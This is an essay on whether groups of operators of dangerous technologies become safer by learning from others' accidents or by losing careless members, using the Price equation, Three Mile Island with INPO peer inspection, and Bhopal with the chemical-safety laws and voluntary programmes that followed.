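# Learning from other actors' disasters, compared with the elimination of careless actors

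## Two ways a group of actors becomes more careful

Learning from other actors' disasters means that one actor changes its practice because of an accident that happened to someone else. Researchers who study organisations call this vicarious learning. The actors may be companies, public utilities, airlines or states that run the same dangerous technology, such as nuclear reactors, chemical plants, passenger aircraft or, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Elimination means that an actor leaves the group because of its own accident, which may destroy or bankrupt it, or lead a government to close it or withdraw its licence. Elimination can make a group more careful even if nobody in it learns anything, because accidents remove the careless members and the careful ones remain.

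Learning and elimination are not always easy to tell apart. An operator that survives its own accident and reforms has learned, but from its own experience. A company that abandons a technology because of someone else's accident has learned from others, even though it leaves the group as a bankrupt company would.

A convenient measure of carefulness is the hazard rate, the probability that an actor has a serious accident in a given year. A group becomes more careful when its members' average hazard rate falls.

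Actors can become more careful through safer operation, which means continuing to use a technology with better safeguards, or through relinquishment, which means giving up the technology or a dangerous use of it. One accident can produce either. Suppose a fertiliser store explodes in a port. A second port keeps handling fertiliser but divides its stocks among smaller, widely spaced sheds. A third still ships fertiliser but no longer stores it near housing, so it has relinquished one use. A fourth refuses the cargo altogether. Counting only new safety rules, or only withdrawals, would miss some of these responses. Refusing the cargo makes the fourth port safer, but it may not reduce the overall risk if the cargo goes through another port instead.

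### The steps that learning requires

Between an accident at one operator and a lower hazard at another lie six steps:

1. Others hear of the event. Operators can hide accidents, and they can hide milder events much more easily. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. A precursor is an earlier, milder event with the same cause as a later disaster, and since nobody can be sure that an event is a precursor until the disaster has come, people have little reason to report it at the time.
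2. Someone finds the cause. If investigators settle on the wrong one, other operators may spend money on a change that does nothing.
3. The finding reaches the others. Lawyers, trade secrecy and language can all hold it up.
4. The others judge that it applies to them. The usual failure here is distancing, in which an operator dismisses the accident by pointing to differences from its own situation: another design, another country, worse-trained staff. Sometimes the differences are real, which makes distancing hard to tell from good judgement.
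5. They change something. The cost falls due now, and the accident it prevents might never have happened to them anyway.
6. The change lasts. Staff retire, budgets shrink, and every year without an accident makes the precaution look less necessary. One remedy is peer inspection, the regular examination of one operator's safety by staff of other operators in the same industry.

The chance of failure compounds along such a chain. If each of the six steps succeeds nine times in ten, the whole chain succeeds about 53% of the time; at eight in ten, it succeeds about 26% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because the real steps are not independent. For instance, a regulator that can order a change can force an operator past the fourth step even if the operator disagrees with the change.

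Some evidence suggests that such outside pressure matters a good deal. *No Firm Is an Island*, a study of large airlines around the world between 1981 and 2011, examined "population-level actors", bodies that draw lessons from a failure and press them on a population of organisations. How fast the airlines learned from failure depended partly on how strongly and actively these bodies monitored them. The study covers only one closely watched industry, so the result may not apply to fields without comparable bodies.

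Elimination requires none of the six steps. If a reckless operator's plant burns down and the operator goes bankrupt, the remaining operators are less hazardous on average than the original group, even if nobody ever finds out why the fire started. But elimination happens only after an event has done enough damage to ruin an operator, whereas learning can start from a near miss or from a warning shot, which is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger visible.

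### Campbell and Popper on cheaper substitutes for dying

Donald T. Campbell (1916–1996), an American psychologist, spent much of his career studying how natural selection relates to learning. In a 1960 essay, restated in a paper published posthumously in Evolution and Cognition (1997), he argued that every real gain in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention. By "blind" he meant that a gain beyond what is already known cannot be foreseen, so successful trials involve no more foresight than failed ones. The process needs a source of variation, consistent selection, and a way to preserve what is selected. Evolution by death meets these conditions, but slowly. Campbell was interested in the shortcuts, which he said substitute for the "winnowing" of organic evolution. His main example is vision. Others are a blind person's cane, which can find the edge of a platform before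 the foot does, radar, and the passing on of beliefs in language.

He attached two conditions that bear on accidents. A shortcut must itself have been discovered through earlier blind trial and error, and using it still involves trial and error. An accident-reporting system fits this description quite well. Somebody had to think of it, quite possibly after a run of disasters, and it still depends on things going wrong somewhere, though less badly or less often.

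Campbell called these shortcuts "vicarious" because they stand in for selection by life and death. Organisation researchers use the word for learning from someone else's experience. A company that learns from its own near miss is therefore learning vicariously only in Campbell's sense.

Campbell (1975), in *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, later extended the idea from organisms to groups. He argued that selection among social systems need not involve the death of any group member. Groups continually borrow ideas and ways of organising from one another, and good practice accumulates if they mostly imitate effective groups and copy the features that made those groups effective. He thought this could "obviously go wrong", since apparent success is only a proxy for real adequacy, and he saw that whatever preserves useful customs also preserves useless ones. Campbell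 told his audience that the address was speculative and not hardheaded science, and most of it concerns religion and morals.

It does give a reason to doubt that selection would steadily improve a small group of powerful actors. Campbell argues that adaptive selection has to push in the same direction for a long time, hundreds of years in the case of societies, and works best when each evolving unit is a small part of its environment. Major nations are few, and each is a large part of the others' environment. When one changes course, it alters the conditions under which the others are selected, and the result may be closer to runaway feedback than to steady improvement. Campbell was writing about states, but his reasoning would also apply to a handful of dominant companies.

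The spread of a practice doesn't prove that it is well suited to its purpose. In the Evolution and Cognition paper, Campbell objected to a colleague's comparison of scientific change with the branching of the Romance languages, because Portuguese is in no way adapted to Portugal. Romanian would serve as well there if it borrowed a dozen or so words for cork gathering. Similarly, a safety practice can spread through an industry because it is cheap or satisfies an insurer, without reducing the hazard.

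Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, held a closely related view. According to *Popper and Darwinism* (2010), he was nearly seventy when he adopted Campbell's term for it, "evolutionary epistemology". Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, described the growth of knowledge as a repeating sequence in which one starts from a problem, proposes a tentative theory, eliminates errors by critical discussion or experiment, and arrives at new problems. He thought that animals go through the sequence too, but that only people have a language that can describe and argue, which puts a theory outside the body of whoever holds it, where others can attack it. Scientists criticise their theories and "try to let them die in their stead", while a believer, whether human or animal, dies with the false belief.

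Another operator's disaster falls somewhere between these cases. It refutes the belief that a certain storage tank is safe, and it may put the company that acted on that belief out of business. Every other company with a similar tank can now give up the same belief without suffering a disaster, provided it accepts that the refutation applies to its own tank. The refutation came from an accident rather than a laboratory experiment, and the people harmed had often never held the belief.

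Popper also insisted that knowledge exists independently of anyone who knows it. He imagined two catastrophes that destroy all machines and everyone's memory of how to use them. Civilisation can recover after much suffering if the libraries survive, but will not re-emerge for many millennia if they are destroyed too. This is a good argument for writing accident reports, but it doesn't show how much they reduce hazard. Popper himself called a man who reads a book with understanding "a rare creature", and a report that nobody reads still contains knowledge in his sense without lowering anyone's hazard.

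Heintz still considers Campbell's project a worthwhile way to explain how science evolves, but criticises its assumption that the processes at work are blind variation and selective retention. Accident investigation seems to fit that assumption poorly, since engineers who find a cracked weld do not try repairs at random. Campbell would presumably reply that the engineers' knowledge came from earlier blind trials. Comparing learning with elimination does not require settling this dispute, because the arithmetic is the same whether or not changes are blind.

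### The Price equation

That arithmetic comes from evolutionary biology. George R. Price derived the equation that bears his name in London, while re-deriving W. D. Hamilton's work on kin selection. It splits the change in any average trait of a population into a part due to who survives and a part due to change in the survivors. With the hazard rate as the trait, it reads:

change in mean hazard = Cov(w, h) / w̄ + E(w × Δh) / w̄

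Here h is an actor's hazard at the start of the year, w is the actor's survival (the probability that it is still in the group at the end of the year), w̄ is the mean of w, and Δh is the change in the actor's hazard over the year. E is the average over all actors in the group at the start. Cov is the covariance, which is negative when actors with high hazard tend to have low survival.

At the end of the year each survivor has a hazard of h + Δh, so the new mean is E(w × (h + Δh)) / w̄. By the definition of covariance, E(w × h) equals Cov(w, h) plus w̄ times the old mean. Subtracting the old mean from the new one therefore leaves the two terms above. The first term is elimination and the second is learning.

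In this example, five of ten operators are careful, with a hazard of 1% a year, and five are reckless, with a hazard of 10%, so the mean is 5.5%. A serious accident always removes an operator from the group, and every survivor cuts its hazard by 3% of its current level in response to the others' accidents.

| | Careful | Reckless | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators at the start | 5 | 5 | 10 |
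| Hazard at the start | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Expected survivors after a year | 4.95 | 4.5 | 9.45 |
| Hazard after elimination alone | 1% | 10% | 5.29% |
| Hazard after elimination and learning | 0.97% | 9.7% | 5.13% |

Since w is 1 − h here, the covariance is minus the variance of h, or −0.002025. Divided by the mean survival of 0.945, this is a fall of 0.21 percentage points from elimination, which takes the mean of h from 5.5% to 5.29%. Learning lowers it by another 0.16 points. The 3% cut from learning is assumed for this example, and a cut of about 4% would make the effect of learning equal to that of elimination.

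The 5.29% is the mean for the pooled survivors of many such groups. In a single group of ten, there is about a 56% chance that nobody has an accident in a given year, in which case elimination has no effect. The mean drops to 5% if one reckless operator is eliminated, but rises to 6% if one careful operator is eliminated by bad luck.

Elimination lowers the mean hazard only to the extent that actors differ, because the elimination term depends on the variance. Ten operators with the same 5.5% hazard would lose members at the same overall rate as the mixed group, but their mean would not change. Learning can therefore weaken elimination by making actors more alike. Suppose the reckless five copied some of the careful five's methods and halved their hazard to 5%. This would be convergence, in which actors that differed in caution adopt similar, more careful practices. The mean would drop at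 once to 3%, and a year of elimination would then lower it by only about 0.04 percentage points.

Elimination also has less effect if operators survive their accidents. If only one serious accident in ten eliminated the operator responsible, a year of elimination would lower the mean from 5.5% to 5.48%, while the effect of the 3% cut would hardly change. Only the histories can show how often the responsible actor disappears.

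The effect of learning also depends on who learns. In the example, reckless operators account for about nine tenths of it, because a 3% reduction in a large hazard is much bigger than a 3% reduction in a small one. If only the careful operators learn, the mean hazard falls by less than 0.02 points. Careful operators are probably also more willing to learn, in which case assuming a uniform 3% reduction overstates the effect of learning.

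The equation follows only the operators present at the start of the year, so newcomers, who may be as reckless as the ones that failed, need separate treatment. An operator that gives up the technology because of another's accident should stay in the count with a hazard of zero, or its departure will look like elimination. The learning term includes every change among the survivors, such as reforms after their own accidents, cheaper instruments they would have bought anyway, and declining care, which would make the term positive. Attributing a fall in an operator's hazard to someone else's disaster therefore requires separate evidence that the operator changed after the disaster and because of it.

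## Three Mile Island and the peer inspection of nuclear plants

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of failure began at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio but did no serious harm. The plant lost the feedwater that removes heat from its reactor's cooling circuit. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a first-hand account by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes what followed. The water in the circuit heated up and expanded, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve on the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the circuit at a steady pressure. The valve stayed open after the pressure dropped, and coolant kept escaping.

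The operators then made an understandable mistake. They relied on the water level in the pressurizer and interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. If the pressure falls far enough, water in the circuit boils and the steam pushes water into the pressurizer, so the level there rises even though the reactor is losing coolant. The operators escaped the consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

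The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, from the inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny, lists warnings from several people who saw what might have happened under other conditions. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, wrote in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. In January 1978, an official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, warned that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority also analysed the problem, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer him. Neither the company nor the NRC passed the warnings on to the utilities. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company did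 not tell its customers about those failures either.

People had heard of the event and found its cause, but learning failed at the third step, getting the finding to other operators. It might well have failed at a later step anyway. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants. The reports could take months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on them. The plant had also had a stuck relief valve a year before the accident. Its managers responded by adding an indicator light to the control room, but the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

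### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost its feedwater. The relief valve opened and stuck open, but the operators believed from the new indicator light that it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. The operators had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling up, so they cut the emergency flow of water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for over two hours. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and part of it melted.

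Very little radioactive iodine, the most worrying radioactive material, escaped. The Kemeny Commission estimated the release at 13 to 17 curies, compared with 7.5 million curies that stayed in the cooling circuit. It also concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not interfered with the emergency pumps.

The commission blamed the operators' deficient training, confusing procedures and badly laid out control room as well as the operators themselves. The NRC had concentrated on the sudden rupture of large pipes, although a 1974 federal safety study had found that small leaks were much more likely and could end just as badly. The commission noted that, by that study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident of this kind within the roughly 400 reactor-years it had already accumulated. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from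 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists recommendations on subjects ranging from training to emergency planning. The political scientist Joseph Rees grouped them under management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism.

J. Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* calls the accident the most important single event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The NRC's action plan, issued the following year, required better control rooms and more training, and the agency inspected plants more often. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* recounts that the NRC also expanded its programme of notices about problems at individual plants, while the industry built a parallel system. Both addressed the failure to pass on the news from Davis-Besse.

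### How INPO inspects its members

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its first president, Admiral E. P. Wilkinson, brought several utility chiefs from his board to an early meeting with the NRC. Every American utility that was operating or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980. INPO still exists, with about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with one of its executives.

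INPO and its members agree on performance standards that exceed what the law requires. INPO then examines each plant through regular visits and continuous operating data. Staff on loan from other utilities bring knowledge of how their own plants handle the same work, and take what they see back to those plants. If the examiners find a large enough gap between a plant's performance and the standards, they write up an "area for improvement" with its causes, and INPO works with the plant to close the gap. Plants fall into four monitoring categories, and just under 70% are now in the one that gets the least attention. INPO also sends all members reports on events at individual plants, with recommendations.

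INPO keeps its evaluation results from the public but shares them with the utilities' chief executives, who care most about one another's opinions. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that the chief executives met several times a year and had to attend a meeting on the plant evaluations. Gallier reports that a utility's head office can also use INPO's data to compare its plants with the rest of the industry. The chairman of American Electric Power told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units, and knew less about two of its coal units. Confidentiality probably helps, because a plant manager has less reason to hide a weakness from inspectors who will not publish it. It also means that outsiders have to take much of INPO's effectiveness on trust.

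*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. A poor evaluation can therefore cost a utility money as well as embarrass it, even if it has no accident.

The NRC backs this system with its power to close a plant. It has also delegated part of its own work to INPO. A board convened by INPO accredits the utilities' training programmes every six years. Five members sit on each case, at least three of them from outside the nuclear utilities, and the NRC checks the process annually. The early money went into training. The number of full-scale control-room simulators at American utilities rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988, while the number of operating plants rose by only about two thirds.

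### Why the utilities accepted it

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the best-known explanation of the industry's support for INPO, drawing on more than a hundred interviews. He argued that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against every nuclear utility, so each utility was a hostage to the worst operator in the industry. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* likewise attributes this support to the industry's recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others. The utilities had just seen public support for nuclear power fall, from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979 according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article that recommends INPO as a model for AI companies.

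The argument explains why a utility would want the others inspected, but it explains less well why a utility would accept inspection itself, since it would do best if only the others took costly precautions. Presumably each accepted inspection in exchange for having the rest inspected. Utilities also had fairly little to lose by sharing information, because most American utilities at the time were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers and had few secrets worth keeping from one another.

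Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, is the usual example of how INPO applied pressure. INPO privately criticised its owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO took its criticism of the company's management to the board only after the shutdown, and in early 1988 the president resigned and the chairman retired. It is therefore hard to credit INPO alone with their departures.

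Peer inspectors can also miss problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, where the 1977 warning had originated, discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The damage had developed over years without INPO or the NRC catching it.

Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear regulation, objects that the big utilities control INPO, that it has no competitor, and that its dues are about as large as a plant's liability insurance premium. In his view, nothing in the arrangement balances the cost of precautions against their benefit. INPO would answer that safe plants run more of the time and so cost less. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

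New reactor companies seem less persuaded. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one belonged to INPO's supplier programme in April 2026. Several said they might join or that it was too early to decide. An accident at one of their reactors would still hurt the established utilities, but these companies have designs to protect and investors to satisfy. Gallier reports that INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements, which some of the companies require before they will talk. Meanwhile, the chair of the NRC has defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. If the NRC does inspect less, INPO loses some of the backing that made its criticism effective at Peach Bottom.

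### Did the plants become safer?

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to study statistically, so researchers use related events that happen more often. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) uses unplanned outages. Most begin with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the reactor. Scrams strain the equipment and give the safety systems another chance to fail.

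The study covers the 47 American plants of more than 200 megawatts that were in commercial operation before 1976. It follows 5,349 operating spells, each running from one outage to the next, between 1976 and 1991. The statistical model, known as a Cox proportional hazards model, has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + xb)

Here h(t) is the risk of an unplanned outage at time t for a reactor that has run continuously until then. The baseline h₀(t) is the pattern over time that all plants share, and a is an effect specific to one plant in one period. The terms in x adjust for the time since refuelling, the length of the previous outage and whether the plant was in its first year. A planned outage ends the observation without counting as a failure. Outages per year would be a misleading measure, because reactors spent more time shut down after the accident, which lowers the count without making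 a running reactor any safer.

| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating spells | 1,967 | 2,081 | 1,301 |
| Average length of a spell, in days | 26.1 | 32.9 | 53.3 |
| Mean outage risk (1976–79 = 1) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 0.73–0.87 | 0.46–0.56 |

The mean risk fell by nearly half, and most of the fall came after 1985. The study follows the same plants throughout, except that one reactor, Browns Ferry 1, had no operating spells in the last period, so the departure of bad plants cannot explain much of the fall. In terms of the Price equation, the improvement came overwhelmingly from change among the survivors.

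David and colleagues stress that the riskiest plants improved most. Of the 15 with the highest initial risk, 12 had a statistically significant fall in outage risk, against three of the 15 with the lowest. The highest estimate for any plant dropped from 2.13 times the original mean to 1.17. The plants converged less in proportional terms. The riskiest plant still had more than eight times the outage risk of the best one, as before the accident. Averaging the published estimates for individual plants gives a fall of roughly 60% for the riskiest 15 (leaving out Browns Ferry 1) and roughly 40% for the least risky 15.

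Several things other than the accident could have produced these numbers:

- Plants improve with experience. But earlier studies had found that this improvement slows sharply after a decade or so, whereas here it sped up as the plants entered their second decade.
- Plants with an unusually bad record tend to look better next time by chance alone. David and colleagues dismiss this because the best plants did not get worse. Yet the only three plants whose estimated risk rose were all among the six with the lowest initial risk, so chance may account for part of the difference between good and bad plants. It cannot explain why the average fell by half.
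- Operators might have set their equipment to tolerate more abnormal conditions before shutting down. The authors think that closer NRC scrutiny left little room for this, though better instruments did allow some legitimate adjustments.
- Utilities had commercial reasons to keep reactors running. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a shock that brought stricter safety regulation and also made state commissions readier to refuse to let utilities recover their operating costs.
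- The Chernobyl disaster happened in April 1986, at the start of the period with the largest improvement.

The last two are the hardest to dismiss. The cost rules resulted partly from Three Mile Island, but a utility that runs its reactors better to protect its revenue has not necessarily learned anything about safety. No group of American plants escaped both INPO and the NRC's reforms, so the study cannot separate their effects. The study concludes only that the reforms may plausibly have played a major role.

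Outages are an imperfect guide to accidents. The first reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants in 1976–79, yet it had the same valve flaw as its neighbour. Both Peach Bottom reactors still had nearly twice the average outage risk in 1986–91, despite INPO's attention. The improvement continued, however, and the NRC reports a nearly tenfold fall in unplanned shutdowns between 1985 and 2007. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade association, NEI, attributes the improvement to utilities' own safety culture and a regulator more attentive to relative risks, as well as to INPO.

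### Responses in other countries

The American government shared the NRC's reports widely. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, has surveyed how other countries responded. France and the Netherlands sent observers. German authorities planned safety meetings while opponents of nuclear power demonstrated, and in Japan the public reacted intensely but officials stayed calm. Regulators in many countries then changed operator training and emergency planning. In France, the national utility later rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators respond to the physical state of the reactor without first having to identify the fault. This change addressed a central problem in the accidents at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

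Sweden went furthest, both in planning to give up nuclear power and in making its plants safer. Nuclear power was already a divisive issue there, and the accident led the parties to agree to a referendum, held in March 1980. All three options on the ballot envisaged an eventual end to nuclear power, and parliament then set 2010 as the date. The government also made the operators fit filtered vents, which let gas out of an overpressurised reactor building while trapping most of the radioactive particles. The first went into service at Barsebäck in 1985, and the other plants had theirs by the end of the decade. Parliament later abandoned the 2010 deadline, and most of the reactors ran past it with the vents still in place.

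The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, reviewed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 launched the Operational Safety Review Team, which sends foreign experts to examine a plant. Missions come only at the host country's request, so a government that fears an embarrassing result can choose not to invite one. No treaty followed, which The Option Space attributes to the absence of harm across borders and to failures that the United States could fix by itself. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later served as the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry set up after Chernobyl.

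### Cancelled reactors and the plant's owner

American utilities cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, but it is not known how many of these cancellations were due to caution learned from Three Mile Island. Before the accident, new orders had nearly stopped, and utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s as demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast and construction costs and interest rates rose. Utilities that cancelled reactors in the 1980s may have had the same financial reasons, along with stricter safety rules that raised the cost further.

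The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, survived the accident and stayed in the nuclear business until it sold its reactors around 2000. The damaged reactor never ran again, and the Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion even if the company could repair the reactor. The undamaged reactor next to it ran for only two months between 1980 and 1985. Yet in 1986–91 the company was operating both that reactor and another, Oyster Creek in New Jersey. These were two of the three plants in the outage study whose estimated risk rose after the accident, though neither increase was statistically significant and the estimated risk at the Three Mile Island reactor remained well below the industry average.

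## Bhopal and the rules for chemical plants in other countries

### The gas release of December 1984

The accident at Three Mile Island did little harm outside the plant. Less than six years later, poison gas from a pesticide factory at Bhopal, in central India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. The factory belonged to Union Carbide India Limited. The American chemical company Union Carbide owned 50.9% of this subsidiary and the Indian government owned 22%, according to the review *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*.

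On the night of 2–3 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a volatile and very toxic liquid used to make pesticide. The two reacted, the tank heated, and about 41 tonnes of gas escaped and drifted over the surrounding neighbourhoods. Union Carbide maintains that an employee added the water deliberately. Indian investigators thought it got in while workers were washing out pipes. Either way, several safeguards should have slowed the reaction or caught the gas.

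| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid cold enough to react slowly | Off since the middle of 1984 |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby, and too small for so much gas |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of service because of a corroded pipe |
| Water jets | Absorb gas in the air | Too weak to reach the top of the vent |

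*The export of hazardous industries in 2015* links these failures to cuts in staffing, pay, training and maintenance at the plant, which was losing money. The plant originally mixed pesticides from small quantities of imported chemicals, on a site the city had zoned for light industry. Competition later led the subsidiary to make the ingredients itself. Even before the disaster, large German and Japanese companies refused to store methyl isocyanate in big tanks, so part of the industry already followed the most obvious lesson of Bhopal.

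Nobody knows how many people died. The first official count was 2,259, and *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* gives more than 3,800. Business Standard, reporting on a 2023 court case, put the toll at 5,295 dead and 568,292 injured. Higher estimates include people who died later. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades, while Amnesty International's *India* (2024) gives a total of at least 22,000. This range is unlikely to narrow, because nobody measured exposure at the time and many exposed people left the city for good.

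### The leak at Institute, West Virginia

Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, a small community in West Virginia. After Bhopal it stopped production there, spent about $5 million on safety improvements and restarted in May 1985. The company told Americans that Institute had better equipment and better-trained staff than Bhopal, and that the same thing could not happen there.

There was already some reason to doubt this. In September 1984, three months before the disaster, a company safety survey had warned that a runaway reaction could occur in the methyl isocyanate tanks at Institute. The company did not send the survey to Bhopal. Federal officials also counted 28 small leaks of the chemical at Institute in the five years before the disaster.

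On 11 August 1985 the Institute plant leaked a cloud of aldicarb oxime, another pesticide ingredient, mixed with a solvent. About 135 people went to hospital and nobody died. The new safety equipment was in a different part of the plant, and the computer system meant to predict a gas cloud's path had no data on aldicarb oxime. The plant was also slow to warn its neighbours.

The leak at the same company's American plant, eight months after Bhopal, did far less harm, but it made Bhopal much harder for American companies to dismiss as a foreign problem. Until then, they could blame the disaster on Indian operators, Indian regulators or the shanty towns around the plant. None of these explained a leak in the United States, at a company under national scrutiny after the worst accident in its history.

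### Right-to-know and process-safety laws

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. *Learning from the past to plan for the future*, a history of waste management, describes the act as partly a response to Bhopal. The act was part of a larger bill renewing the programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, which Congress had to deal with anyway. The Senate passed its version of that bill about six weeks after the leak at Institute.

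The act gives plants four main duties:

- A plant that holds more than a set quantity of an extremely hazardous substance must notify state and local planners, who prepare an emergency plan.
- It must report a dangerous accidental release immediately.
- It must give planners and the fire department a list of the hazardous chemicals on its site every year.
- If it makes, processes or uses enough of certain toxic chemicals, it must also report each year how much of them it released. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes these figures as the Toxics Release Inventory.

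The inventory sets no limit on emissions and relies on publicity. In 1988, just before the first figures came out, the head of the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years. But the inventory mostly records routine pollution. A large tank of poison gas that has never leaked adds nothing to a plant's total, although a tank like that is what endangered Bhopal. The other three duties address that danger more directly.

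The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a process-safety rule in 1992. It requires operators to analyze systematically what could go wrong in a hazardous process and to repeat the analysis at least every five years. They must also maintain their safety equipment, investigate near misses as well as accidents, and audit themselves every three years. Before changing a process, they must assess the effect on safety in writing. Under such a rule, Bhopal's managers could not lawfully have switched off the refrigeration without a written assessment. The rule applies to any process with at least 250 pounds of methyl isocyanate, and the tank at Bhopal lost about 90,000 pounds.

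Bhopal was only part of the reason for the US process-safety rule, which came more than seven years after the disaster. An explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in October 1989, and the following year Congress ordered the regulator to issue the rule.

The European Community already had a law on major chemical hazards, adopted in 1982 after a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy. It required operators of dangerous plants to analyse their hazards, prepare for emergencies and inform their neighbours. After Bhopal and a 1986 warehouse fire near Basel that poisoned the Rhine, amendments tightened the thresholds for several toxic gases and extended the rules on storage. A new version in 1996 required governments to control the distance between hazardous plants and housing. Its preamble cites two accidents outside Europe as the reason, Bhopal and the gas explosions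 at Mexico City in November 1984.

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a convention on major industrial accidents in 1993. Under the convention, a country that bans a substance or process because it could cause a major accident has to make its reasons available to importing countries. An accompanying recommendation asks multinational companies to protect workers equally in all their plants, regardless of country. Only around twenty countries have ratified the convention, including India but not the United States.

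Engineers responded faster than governments. In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, with support from chemical companies, founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety to develop and publish methods for preventing accidents. The center published its first guide, on hazard analysis, the same year. Companies were free to ignore it, but the 1992 rule made hazard analysis compulsory. Some companies also changed their processes. DuPont began to make methyl isocyanate in a closed system that consumed it almost at once, which removed the need for a large tank.

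### Responsible Care as a test of voluntary learning

The industry's main voluntary response was Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted in October 1989. Canada's trade association had started a programme of the same name a few years earlier. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the American programme made its members cleaner.

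The chemical companies' motive for the programme was much like that of the nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between companies. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

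Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed actions but set no required results. King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste. Companies assessed their own progress. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a company for doing too little.

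King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, which gave them figures for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and added up the releases. They then compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business:

relative emissions = E − (α + β₁s + β₂s²)

Here E is the plant's weighted emissions and s is its size. The terms in brackets predict the emissions of a typical plant of that size, with α, β₁ and β₂ estimated separately for each line of business and each year. A positive result means the plant is dirtier than expected. King and Lenox standardised these results and averaged them for each firm.

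Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. This version is a weak test, because it can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left after 1990, and few did. The evidence gives no sign that the programme helped, but it doesn't establish that it did harm.

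Weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. The rate of improvement rose after 1990 among non-members but hardly changed among members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

A later study covering 1988 to 2001, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

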